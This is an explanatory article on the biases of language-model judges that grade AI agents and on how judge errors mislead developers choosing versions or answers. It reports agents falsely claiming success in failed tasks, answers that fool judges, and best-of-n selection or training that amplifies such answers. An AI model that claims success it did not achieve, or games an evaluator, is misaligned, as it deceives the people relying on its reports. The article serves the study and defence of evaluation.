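If fluent writing raises a judge's score, the remedy depends on why. If the judge rewards length, a developer could set a word limit for the agent's writing. If the judge treats the agent's claims as true, the developer could hide the agent's closing message from it. Neither change would help much if the judge can't determine whether the work is correct.

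| Possible reason | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The judge prefers longer answers | Add redundant text to one answer |
| The judge prefers familiar wording, including its own | Reword an answer to make it more or less predictable |
| The judge trusts confident claims of success | Add or remove the agent's claim |
| One good impression raises unrelated scores | Improve one quality and watch the scores for the others |
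| The judge can't check the work, so it rewards what looks plausible | Give the judge the evidence or tools to check |

Most of the tests so far used summaries, conversations or code, and none involved an economic choice like the one between suppliers A and B.

### Longer answers

Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena benchmarks, found that judges tended to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family. A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it contains more useful information, so testing the effect of length alone requires adding words without adding content.

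In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple did this with summaries of documents. They had a language model write two paraphrases with the same content, then added redundant text to one. Five small open models then picked the better summary or called a tie. In a second test, the researchers instead made the tone of one summary more assertive. The table shows how far each change moved the judges' choices towards the altered summary, as a range across the five judges.

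| How the judge decides | Shift from padding | Shift from confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict and a short explanation | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
| Writes notes with quotations first, then scores from the notes alone | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

Listing criteria made the judges easier to sway. Fluency was one of the criteria, and judges can mistake padding for completeness. The printed prompt for this method also has the judge give its verdict before its explanation, so it can choose first and apply the criteria afterwards.

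The note-taking method may be stable partly because it produces many ties. Judges using it rated 82% to 94% of the unaltered pairs as ties, which is correct for two paraphrases but could hide small differences between other answers. Tapwal and colleagues reported no confidence intervals, and their judges had only seven to nine billion parameters.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues tested larger judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their pairs of answers in which the wrong answer was padded. Most judges scored above 90% on most of the study's measures. On 245 harder pairs, which at least one judge had got wrong, the best judge, Sonnet, scored 74 points higher than the worst on resistance to padding.

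That gap overstates the effect of length, because a judge gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both with and without the padding. A judge that is wrong both times scores zero, even though the padding didn't change its choice. Chang and colleagues' judges also gave long, wrong investment rationales low scores despite their length.

### Familiar wording and the judge's own style

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gave the n words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

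perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a reply begins "Your refund has been", and the model gives the next words, "processed" and "successfully", a probability of 0.5 each. Their perplexity is (0.5 × 0.5)^(−1/2) = 2. If the reply instead continues with "wired", at 0.02, and "today", at 0.5, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each word were one of ten equally likely options. (The probabilities are invented, and real models use pieces of words.) Perplexity depends on the model used to measure it, and a low value doesn't make the statement true.

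Li cites Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that judges prefer low-perplexity text, and Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that judges favour their own output. The two preferences could have the same cause. A model tends to write words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity when the same model judges it. If low perplexity is the cause, another model's text should get the same advantage when it is equally predictable to the judge.

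A judge may also favour its own family's answers because they are better. Li partly controlled for this by comparing how often judges accepted different agents' failed runs on the same tasks. On AgentRewardBench, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures. All 15 evaluators were more lenient towards Claude, by 5.0 points on average, so most of that gap is probably not self-preference. A Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often than other agents' failures, also close to the average for all evaluators.

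The newer judges that Li ran on tau-bench conversations show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted Claude's failures 22.8 points more often than GPT-4o's. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini also favoured Claude, by 16.6 and 19.3 points, even though GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI. Claude's failed runs therefore seem to have some quality that convinces judges from all three companies. Familiar wording could be part of the reason, but Li didn't measure perplexity.

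Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes a bias towards certain coding styles. Faros sells tools for managing software teams, and it evaluated its own judge, which scores patches from 0 to 1 against a checklist without running them. The evaluation used 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For patches that passed none of the tests, a model that solved 16% of all the tasks received an average score of 0.86, higher than a model that solved 33%.

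The scores also varied when the model stayed the same. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 when it ran in a program called Agentless and 0.47 when it ran in another called SWE-agent. Faros attributes the difference to style. But the program also affects what the model does, so some of the failed patches may have been closer to correct than others. Faulty tests, which OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, could also have failed some correct patches.

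Faros AI then altered failed patches without changing their broken logic.

| Change to the patch | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Add comments | −0.009 |
| Add comments claiming that the patch is correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Remove the original comments | −0.006 |
| Add logging, error handling and comments (149 Python patches) | −0.05 |

None of these additions raised the score noticeably, so Faros infers by elimination that the judge responds to the overall structure of the code. A direct test would be to rewrite a broken patch in another model's style, confirm that it still behaves the same way, and score it again.

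### Confident claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies failed runs in which the agent claimed success. The main data are 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The benchmark's check marked 1,730 of them as failed, and Advani sorted these with a program that looked for certain phrases in the closing message. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failed conversations, and in 753 it admitted that it couldn't finish, asked for confirmation or passed the customer to a person. The other 361 were ambiguous. People checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

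Five judges graded about 300 of the conversations. Advani used AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the judges told false claims of success from genuine successes. No judge scored above 0.64 with any prompt.

Three of Advani's judges gave conversations with confident assertions a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than conversations in which the agent admitted failure. Advani argues that confident language misled the judges, but the gap doesn't show that confidence caused the lower scores. An agent that writes "I'm unable to apply that refund" gives the judge good evidence that it failed. The conversations may also differ in other ways.

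Advani also removed parts of the conversation, which tests the explanation more directly.

| Judge | AUROC, full conversation | Closing message removed | All of the agent's prose removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

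Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08. With roughly 100 conversations of each kind, changes this small could be chance. The judges still did badly when they had only the customer's requests and the tools' output, which suggests that confident prose was not the main problem.

In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure as confident claims of completion, which flipped the judges' verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. This is better evidence of cause, but the rewrite replaces a true statement with a false one, so it tests whether judges believe false claims rather than whether they prefer better writing.

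Li tested a similar idea on code in a randomised experiment. He used 2,100 patches, one from each of 21 agents on each of 100 SWE-bench Verified problems. Each judge graded three versions of every patch, in random order.

| Version | What the judge received |
|---|---|
| Control | The problem and the patch |
| Own message | The same, plus the agent's final message about this patch |
| Placebo | The same, plus a final message by the same agent about a different problem |

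The control had to be new because a judge's verdict on the same patch can change. When the judges graded the same patches again, their verdicts matched the earlier ones only 88.5% to 92.4% of the time. If Li had compared the new versions with those earlier verdicts, he could have mistaken this variation for an effect of the message.

The placebo message has the agent's usual tone but contains no information about the patch. If both the placebo and the agent's own message raised acceptance, the judge would probably be reacting to the tone or to the presence of a message. If only the agent's own message did, the cause would more likely be its content.

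| Judge | Own message against control, failed patches accepted | 95% interval | Placebo against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 points | −4.16 to +0.99 | −0.24 points |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 points | −2.84 to +1.67 | −0.73 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 points | −1.83 to +3.51 | −0.12 points |

Neither message had a detectable effect on false acceptance. A p-value is the probability of a rise at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect. After Li adjusted for testing three judges, all three p-values were 1.0. The intervals suggest that an average rise above 1.0 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge, is unlikely, though a smaller rise is still possible. The effect on Gemini varied between agents, from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 11, but each agent had only about 40 failed patches, and Li treats that pattern as exploratory.

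The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Advani's judges also changed little when the closing message was missing. The remaining difference could arise because Advani compared claims of success with admissions of failure, while Li compared a message with no message. Submitting a patch already implies that the work is done, so adding "I fixed the bug" may make little difference. In a customer-service conversation, the closing message may be the clearest statement of the outcome. The studies also used different models as judges.

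None of these explanations has been tested. A researcher could test them by running Li's three versions on tau2-bench and adding a fourth that admits failure. For now, Li's experiment is the better evidence about cause, at least for code. Advani's results show that judges often miss false claims of success, but they don't show that confident wording is the main reason.

The persuasive comments that Faros AI added to patches also had almost no effect. But a confident tone did sway the small judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested, which chose between summaries with the same content. Tone may matter most when two answers differ in little else.

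### One good impression and the other scores

A judge that likes one quality of an answer may give it higher marks for others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes possible examples from a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to improve its score. In one set of tests, a judge rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness.

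| Fault in the code | Judge's score | Human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| A service keeps reserving memory and never releases it, so it crashes under sustained load | 4 (robustness) | 1 |
| A screen component never cancels its subscriptions to events, so memory fills up | 4 (overall) | 2 |
| A library contains real passwords or keys and silently discards every error | 4 | not given |

In the first case, the judge praised the code as idiomatic and conventionally named. Naming doesn't affect whether a program runs out of memory, so this could be a halo effect. Another possibility is that the judge missed the fault and praised what it could see.

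Wahi considers the third case the most revealing. The judge identified the code that discards errors but approved of it as "defensive". Wahi calls this misvaluation, not inattention. A developer might reduce inattention by instructing the judge to check more carefully, but correcting misvaluation requires giving it a different standard.

Wahi added rules that limited the score when code had a memory leak or an uncancelled subscription, but agreement with the reference scores didn't improve. The judge matched 25 of 54 reference scores with the original instructions and between 23 and 25 in the four rounds of changes that followed. The three code reviews are selected examples, so they don't show how common either problem is.

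A proper test of the halo effect would improve only the names in a program and check whether its robustness score rises. Faros AI has partial evidence from making patches worse. When it added unnecessary logging and error handling, scores fell most on the items about whether the patch stayed within its intended scope. The penalty was therefore mainly on the relevant items, but an improvement may affect unrelated scores differently than a flaw does.

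Ratings can also affect each other usefully, as when Arunkumar's question about outcomes improved GPT-6 Luna's quality ratings.

### When the judge can't check the work

A judge that can't verify a result may reward whatever usually goes with success. Advani found signs of this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. Three judges received a list of the agent's requests to the apps but none of its prose. They had to separate 100 failed runs that the agent had reported as successes from 100 failed runs that it had reported as failures.

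GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.54, with a prompt explaining that an agent can't complete a task that requires changes if it only reads data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37 without the task description and 0.27 with the explanation. It tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures. According to Advani, the judges treated long, complex lists of requests as a sign that the work was done. Fluency can't explain this, because the judges had no writing to grade.

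Missing information doesn't fully explain the judges' errors, either. A small statistical classifier that Advani trained on labelled runs reached 0.95 on new tasks from the same lists. On tau2-bench, a similar classifier caught 72% of the false successes when it could flag 10% of the runs for human review, while the best judge caught 13%. Unlike the judges, these classifiers had learned from labelled examples of the same benchmark. When Advani trained one on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7.

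Two earlier results also fit this explanation. Kumar and colleagues' judges improved greatly once they had the source, and the judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* were misled even without persuasive wording.

When two answers are close in quality, superficial features can also decide the verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges pairs of answers by the same model to the same question. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases. Having the judge write its own rubric first reduced contradictions between its verdicts when the answers were swapped by 16.1%.

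That doesn't necessarily contradict Tapwal and colleagues' finding that criteria made judges easier to sway, because the two studies measured different things. A judge that always picks the longer answer is consistent, even though length sways it.

### Are the judge's stated reasons its real ones?

A judge's explanation might reveal which of these causes affected the verdict, but only if it accurately describes what led to that verdict. Tapwal and colleagues tested this by labelling one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of program. They first swapped the labels, then told the judge the correct ones.

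After the correction, the judge changed its choice in 76% to 85% of cases when it gave a verdict directly, but in only 5% to 22% when it had to write its evidence first and score from that alone. The summaries were the same throughout, so the original verdicts can't have been based on the text alone. Some judges may have changed their answer just because someone corrected them, and the test doesn't separate that from the effect of the label.

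The researchers also looked at cases where the labels left the verdict unchanged, and measured how far the explanation had moved. A program turned each explanation into a list of numbers and compared the lists:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81 would require a similarity of about −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The numbers may instead be the shares of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines.

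A second measure, which is easier to interpret, counts how often the explanation matched the label's description while the verdict stayed the same. This happened about 43% of the time for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 10% for the other three judges. A changed explanation isn't necessarily false, since a summary can be better for several reasons and a judge may mention different ones each time. But a developer can't assume the explanation gives the actual reason for the verdict.

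Wahi suspects that the order of the output encourages such explanations. If a judge has to write the score first, the text that follows can become a defence of that score. Wahi moved the explanation ahead of the score without changing the wording of the scoring rubric. Exact matches with the reference scores rose from 23 of the 54 code directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%), and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points on the five-point scale.

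The judge had matched 25 directories with the original instructions, so the gain was only three. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the 54, and a language model tuned to their scores had scored the rest. The change in order may have made the judge agree more with that model, and not with people. Even a real gain wouldn't prove that the earlier explanations were excuses, because writing the explanation first also lets the judge work through the code before scoring it.

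## What happens when judge scores decide which agent or answer wins?

Developers often use a judge to make choices, such as whether to ship a new version of an agent or which of several answers to send. When the candidates are close, an error that barely changes an average score can determine which one is chosen.

### How a decline can look like a gain

Suppose a new version of the refund agent is slightly worse than the old one, and the judge is more lenient towards its failures.

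| Invented figures | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 58% |
| Judge accepts successful runs | 90% | 90% |
| Judge accepts failed runs | 20% | 30% |
| Success rate the judge reports | 62.0% | 64.8% |

The new version's score is 0.90 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.42 = 0.648. Its score from the judge rose by 2.8 points even though the agent got two points worse.

Collot and colleagues' formula for the success rate that a judge reports helps to show where the error comes from. With p for the true success rate, and a and f for the judge's acceptance rates on successes and failures, it can be written as

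q = f + Y × p

where Y = a − f is the Youden index. With fixed error rates, the reported gap is Y times the true gap. Any change in the rates adds a second term:

δ = (a_new − a_old) × p_new + (f_new − f_old) × (1 − p_new)

reported gap = Y_old × true gap + δ

Subtracting the true gap gives the error in the comparison:

error = δ − (1 − Y_old) × true gap

In the example, Y_old is 0.70 and δ is 0.10 × 0.42, or 4.2 points. The reported gap is 0.70 × (−2) + 4.2 = 2.8 points, so the error is 4.8 points. Li points out in deriving this formula that δ makes up most of the error when the true gap between two versions is small. If the new version had succeeded in 80% of its runs, the judge would have reported a gain of 16 points instead of the true 20, which would have led to the right decision despite the error.

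### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li measured these errors on the 35 coding agents whose patches he had judges grade. Before collecting any of the verdicts, he fixed a list of 20 pairs of successive versions. In 12 of them, a newer model replaces an older one, such as GPT-5.1 for GPT-5. The others change the agent program, the reasoning effort or the variant of the model. Both versions in a pair had attempted the same 250 problems. With three judges, that makes 60 comparisons. (A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, so Li reports its results separately.)

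Li calculated the gap between the versions in each comparison twice, once from the project tests and once from the judge's verdicts, each with a 95% interval. He counted an upgrade as an improvement if the whole interval was above zero. Nine of the 20 upgrades were improvements according to the tests, and 11 were inconclusive.

The judge's verdicts led to the same conclusion as the tests in 49 of the 60 comparisons. In three, they missed an improvement. In the other eight, they indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't establish. The table shows two upgrades where this happened.

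| Upgrade | Gap by the tests (95% interval) | Gap by the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the same model with high effort and a newer agent program | −0.4 points (−5.2 to +4.4) | +8.0 (GPT-5 mini), +9.6 (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | +4.0 points (−1.2 to +8.9) | +10 to +16 (all three judges) |

These eight results may still be right. In six of them, the new version also did better on the tests, but by too little to rule out chance. A developer who relied on the judge would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

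The same judges ranked the 35 agents well, but many of those agents have widely different success rates. Half of the upgrades, by contrast, changed the success rate by less than five points. The judges' average error on an upgrade was 3.8 points, and the largest was 11.6.

Li also simulated a judge with the same overall accuracy but with errors that didn't depend on the agent. This judge disagreed with the tests' conclusions in about 33% of comparisons, against 18% for the real judges. A likely reason is that such a judge shrinks every gap and so misses real improvements. The real judges also shrank the gaps, by about four points on average, but they favoured the newer version by 6.8 points. These errors partly cancelled, so the judges overstated the typical upgrade by 2.8 points. The judges did not turn a clear improvement into a clear decline in any of the 60 comparisons, although GPT-6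 Sol confidently reversed the order of the two tau-bench agents on retail tasks.

### Stronger agents' failures pass more often

The judges favoured newer versions at least partly because they were more lenient towards stronger agents. Li measured this leniency by again comparing different agents' failures on the same problems.

The more problems an agent solved, the more often the judges accepted its failures. The rank correlation was 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol. The judges accepted failures by the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures by the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' successes, but that difference was smaller, so they were worse at telling successes from failures for stronger agents than for weaker ones.

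Li later repeated the analysis on eight agents built with a different program, OpenHands, and found an average correlation of 0.94. Only four of the 40,320 ways to match eight success rates to eight agents give a correlation that strong in either direction. But the agents attempted the same 250 problems, so the result extends the pattern to other agents but not to other tasks. On AgentRewardBench, the correlation was positive for all 15 evaluators, but with only four agents, this could be due to chance.

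Some of the stronger agents' failures might have been correct patches that faulty tests rejected. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed the disputed patches, it disputed the accepted failures of weak and strong agents about equally often, which is evidence against this as the main explanation. A stronger agent's bad patch may instead contain a smaller mistake, or look more like a good one. Li's data can't distinguish these possibilities. The agents' closing messages can't be the cause, because the judges saw only the patches.

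### Correcting the score with old error rates

A developer who has measured a judge's error rates on the old version might use them to correct the new version's score. Rearranging the formula for q gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

corrected p_new = (q_new − f_old) / Y_old

In the refund example, the corrected rate is (0.648 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.64. The correction raises the apparent gain from 2.8 points to 4, although the agent got worse. It restores the gap to full size, but it also divides the extra leniency, δ, by the Youden index of 0.70, so 4.2 points of leniency become an error of 6 points.

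The correction would have been exact if the judge's error rates had stayed the same. It can also help when the error rates change but the true gap is large. For the version that succeeded in 80% of its runs, the corrected gain would have been 22.9 points, closer to the true gain of 20 than the uncorrected 16.

On Li's coding agents, the correction increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by the judge's Youden index, which was low on these pairs, with medians between 0.19 and 0.38. An index of 0.25 makes the effect of any change in the error rates four times as large. In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected success rate was below zero or above 100%, and Li had to set it to the nearer limit.

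Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance errors. The correction multiplied the average error by 1.7 for the simulated judge whose errors don't depend on the agent, and by 5.2 for the real judges, so chance alone doesn't explain the increase for the real judges. The correction did less harm on AgentRewardBench, where it raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and with Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding problems it graded, where the error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

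A developer needs reference labels for the new version's runs to find out whether the error rates have changed. Those labels would also show directly how often the new version succeeds.

### Close pairs of customer-service agents

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found a similar difference between distant and close pairs on tau2-bench. They tested 25 agents, built on 14 models from six companies, in conversations with a simulated customer. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the whole conversation, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and rated it from 1 to 7. They compared its ratings with the benchmark's reward, which comes mostly from checks of the database.

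The judge's ranking of the 25 agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the reference. The table shows how often the judge preferred the agent with the lower success rate.

| Measured gap in success rate | Judge preferred the worse agent |
|---|---|
| 10 points or more (211 pairs) | 0.9% |
| Less than 10 points (87 pairs) | 31% |
| Less than 5 points | 45% |

Choosing at random would pick the worse agent 50% of the time. The 95% interval for the middle figure is 11.6% to 50.0%, so the judge may have been anywhere from fairly good to no better than chance on close pairs.

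Some of those reversals may come from errors in the reference. The measured success rates have standard errors of three to six points, so when two agents are less than five points apart, the one with the lower rate may be the better one. Bodhwani and colleagues argue that such noise isn't the main cause. They compared five ways of scoring the agents and found that 60 of the close pairs were reversed by at least one method, but only four were reversed by all five. If the reference had often been wrong, good judges should have reversed the same pairs. But the reversals would also be scattered if many of the agents were equally good, because there would be no correct order for the judges to find.

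At least one reversal is harder to explain by noise. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 87%, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 77% of its conversations, each with a standard error of about three points. The judges Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still ranked GPT-5.4 second, and they ranked that version of Opus 4.6 fourth and ninth, respectively.

Averaging four judges' scores was no better than using Claude Opus 4.8 alone, since both methods reversed 27 of the 87 close pairs. Bodhwani and colleagues did better by leaving a pair undecided if the difference in the judge's scores could be due to chance. The judge then ranked only 31% to 49% of the close pairs, and got 14.8% of those wrong. Recalibrating the judge for different types of customer failed. Its correlation with the reference rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting, but was only 0.68 on types of customer left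 out of the fitting.

The judge's scores also depended on the question it was asked. A second prompt hid the tool calls and the task, and asked the judge how satisfying the conversation felt to the customer. The judge gave a version of Qwen3-32B that succeeded 37% of the time about the same score as GPT-5.4 (5.60 and 5.56 out of 7). Human satisfaction ratings were also a poor guide to success. Three people rated 150 conversations without knowing the outcomes, and 23 of the 40 they found satisfying (57.5%) had failed, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample.

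### Choosing the best of several answers

A judge can also choose between answers to a single request. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers, the judge scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Versions of Llama wrote four answers to each prompt, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100.

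Landesberg calls the reference an oracle, but it is not an infallible one. It is a score between 0 and 1 that came with each answer in the released data. He uses these scores unchanged and describes them as proxies for true quality. The main result is the recovery rate:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of the best choices − average quality of random choices)

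Recovery is 0% for random choice and 100% for always choosing the answer with the highest reference score. In an example from Landesberg, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random choice has an average quality of 0.7425. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random, and recovery is 0%. If the judge ties only the best two for the top score, the average quality rises to 0.80, and recovery is (0.80 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425), or 37%.

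GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across all answers, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The overall correlation is higher than these choices would suggest because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad answers from every model. Such differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Reflecting these differences gives a judge's scores a decent overall correlation, but doesn't help it choose between four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27.

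Ties made the choice harder because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same one in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference tied in only 16.1%. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the two answers directly, ties fell to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on the same 7,000 pairs. That somewhat overstates the benefit, because 500 of them included a deliberately bad answer. In a smaller test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5, although GPT-5's result comes from only 40 prompts.

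Recovery also depends on the judge and the answers. On a sample of 500 prompts, it ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. Adding an obviously bad answer to each set in the main study raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, but GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four answers apart. The wide range of agents in Bodhwani and colleagues' study similarly raised their correlation, which was 0.94.

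Landesberg found a recovery of 30% on 512 maths problems whose answers are objectively right or wrong, so low recovery isn't limited to chat answers with uncertain reference scores.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, can select answers the judge overrates even when no one is looking for the judge's mistakes. Suppose 60% of an agent's answers are correct and the judge gives them 8 out of 10. Another 39% are wrong and get 5. The last 1% are wrong in a way the judge mistakes for excellence, and they get 10. How often the selected answer is correct then depends on n.

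| Answers to choose from (invented) | Judge's average score for the chosen answer | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 60% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 94% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 37% |

The chosen answer is correct only if at least one of the n answers is right and none fools the judge, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.39ⁿ. Selection helps at first because the judge can recognise ordinary mistakes. As n grows, the set is more likely to include an answer with the rare mistake that the judge can't recognise, and that answer is always chosen. The judge's average score keeps rising even when accuracy falls, so the developer can't detect the decline from the scores.

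Training can make answers that fool the judge common, even if they start out rare. Suppose a developer repeatedly takes the answer the judge scores highest out of four for each prompt and trains the agent to imitate these winners. If the agent copies them perfectly, the share of answers that fool the judge rises from 1% to 4%, 15%, 47% and then 92% over four rounds. A developer who checked 50 answers before training would have had a 61% chance of finding none that fooled the judge. Real training doesn't copy winners perfectly, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

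Researchers have seen the same pattern with reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer and then used to train other models. Li cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that optimising a model against a fixed reward model eventually lowers the true reward while the reward model's score keeps rising. Human graders can have the same problem. Li also cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make people accept more of the trained model's wrong answers.

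Bodhwani and colleagues give an example of what a search could find, using a state check as the reference. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 under 12 configurations, four of them deliberately crippled. In one of those four, the conversation stopped after six steps.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Satisfaction prompt | Prompt with tool calls and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67% | 4.62 | 4.08 |
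| High temperature | 65% | 4.87 | 4.17 |
| Stopped after six steps | 0% | 4.87 | 2.70 |

Of the 12 configurations, the one that never completed a task tied for the highest satisfaction score. Its conversations seemed helpful at each turn and ended before the customer could find out that nothing had been done. An automated search that selected for customer satisfaction could have chosen it. Scoring with the prompt that included the tool calls and covered policy and task completion would have prevented that choice.

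This was one round of scoring, and nobody trained an agent on the results. Landesberg didn't train a model against his judges either, and he says extending his findings to training is an analogy. Systems that repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score, like the one described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, fall between selection and training. Each round changes what the judge grades, so the error rates a developer measured before the first round may no longer apply.

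## Where are judge scores safe to use?

A judge is useful for finding runs worth reading, grading the writing, and separating agents whose success rates are far apart. Its scores are a poor basis for choosing between two versions of an agent with similar success rates, and it shouldn't be the only check on a payment. For each use, a developer has to ask whether code could check the result instead and, if not, how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

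### What settles each criterion?

Suppose the purchasing agent orders the 100 parts, writes a memo to the purchasing manager and tells the other suppliers they weren't chosen. The developer can sort the grading criteria by what would settle a disagreement about each.

| Criterion (invented) | What settles it | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| The system contains one order for 100 units | The database | Code |
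| The agent was allowed to spend this much | The access rules | Code |
| The parts arrive by Friday | The delivery date in the offer | Code |
| No permitted offer had a lower total cost | Arithmetic on the listed offers | Code |
| The memo gives the real reason for rejecting offer C | The meaning of the memo, compared with the offers | Judge |
| The messages to the other suppliers are polite and complete | A careful reading | Judge |
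| A second supplier is worth an extra $60 | The company's priorities | People |

Code should check state, permissions, deadlines and arithmetic, because the answer is in a record or follows from a calculation, and the agent's writing can't affect it. A language-model judge can score meaning, tone and completeness once someone has compared its verdicts with people's on similar material. The company's managers have to decide how much a second supplier is worth, because that isn't a matter of fact. If they write their decision as a rule, code can then apply it.

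Some criteria need to be split between code and a judge. In one ShellBench task, an agent reconciles freight charges, and the rubric forbids it to recommend a duplicate payment or an incorrect invoice total. Koc and colleagues report that 214 of 531 submissions failed this criterion. The judge had to find the amounts in files the agent had written. If the task had required each payment in a fixed field, as AutomationBench does with decisions, code could have compared the amounts with the invoices, and the judge would have needed to grade only the explanation.

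A criterion's label can also hide what it measures. Another ShellBench criterion, counted as a safety criterion, requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup. Of 531 submissions, 422 failed it, but a submission also fails if it never mentions the pickup. Koc and colleagues judge that agents can fail six of the ten safety criteria they failed most often, on the tasks chosen for public release, just by not mentioning the issue. A developer who wants to know how often agents do something harmful should grade omissions separately.

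### Hard checks first

In a combined design, code runs the hard checks first, and the judge scores only what remains:

score = 0 if any hard check fails; otherwise, the judge's score on the remaining criteria

Of the supplier memos, the polished one for offer B scored 14 points and the plain one for offer A scored 13, even though picking the best offer was worth five points. If a hard check rejects dominated offers, the memo for B scores 0 however well it is written, and the memo for A keeps the 8 points it earned for its writing.

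*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide grading between code and judges. It tests the language model inside a telephone agent, where one program transcribes the caller's speech and another speaks the model's replies. In its 490 scenarios, a second language model plays the caller, and simulated company systems respond to the inputs the agent sends.

In one scenario, a dairy cooperative's agent phones a farmer to ask how much milk she will supply that evening. She will supply none because one of her cows has an infection. The system records this only if the agent sends the right collection centre, shift and category of reason. Code can check those values, but a judge has to assess whether the agent pressed the farmer to supply milk anyway.

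| Grader | What it receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The tool calls and their results | Whether the agent made the required calls, with the right values and in the right order, and avoided prohibited ones |
| Scenario judge | The agent's instructions, the transcript, the tool results and the facts established by code | Whether the caller consented, for example, or whether the agent's claims match the tool results |
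| Conversation judge | The transcript and the agent's instructions, but not the task's goal or the expected actions | Whether the agent remembered what the caller said and gave relevant replies |

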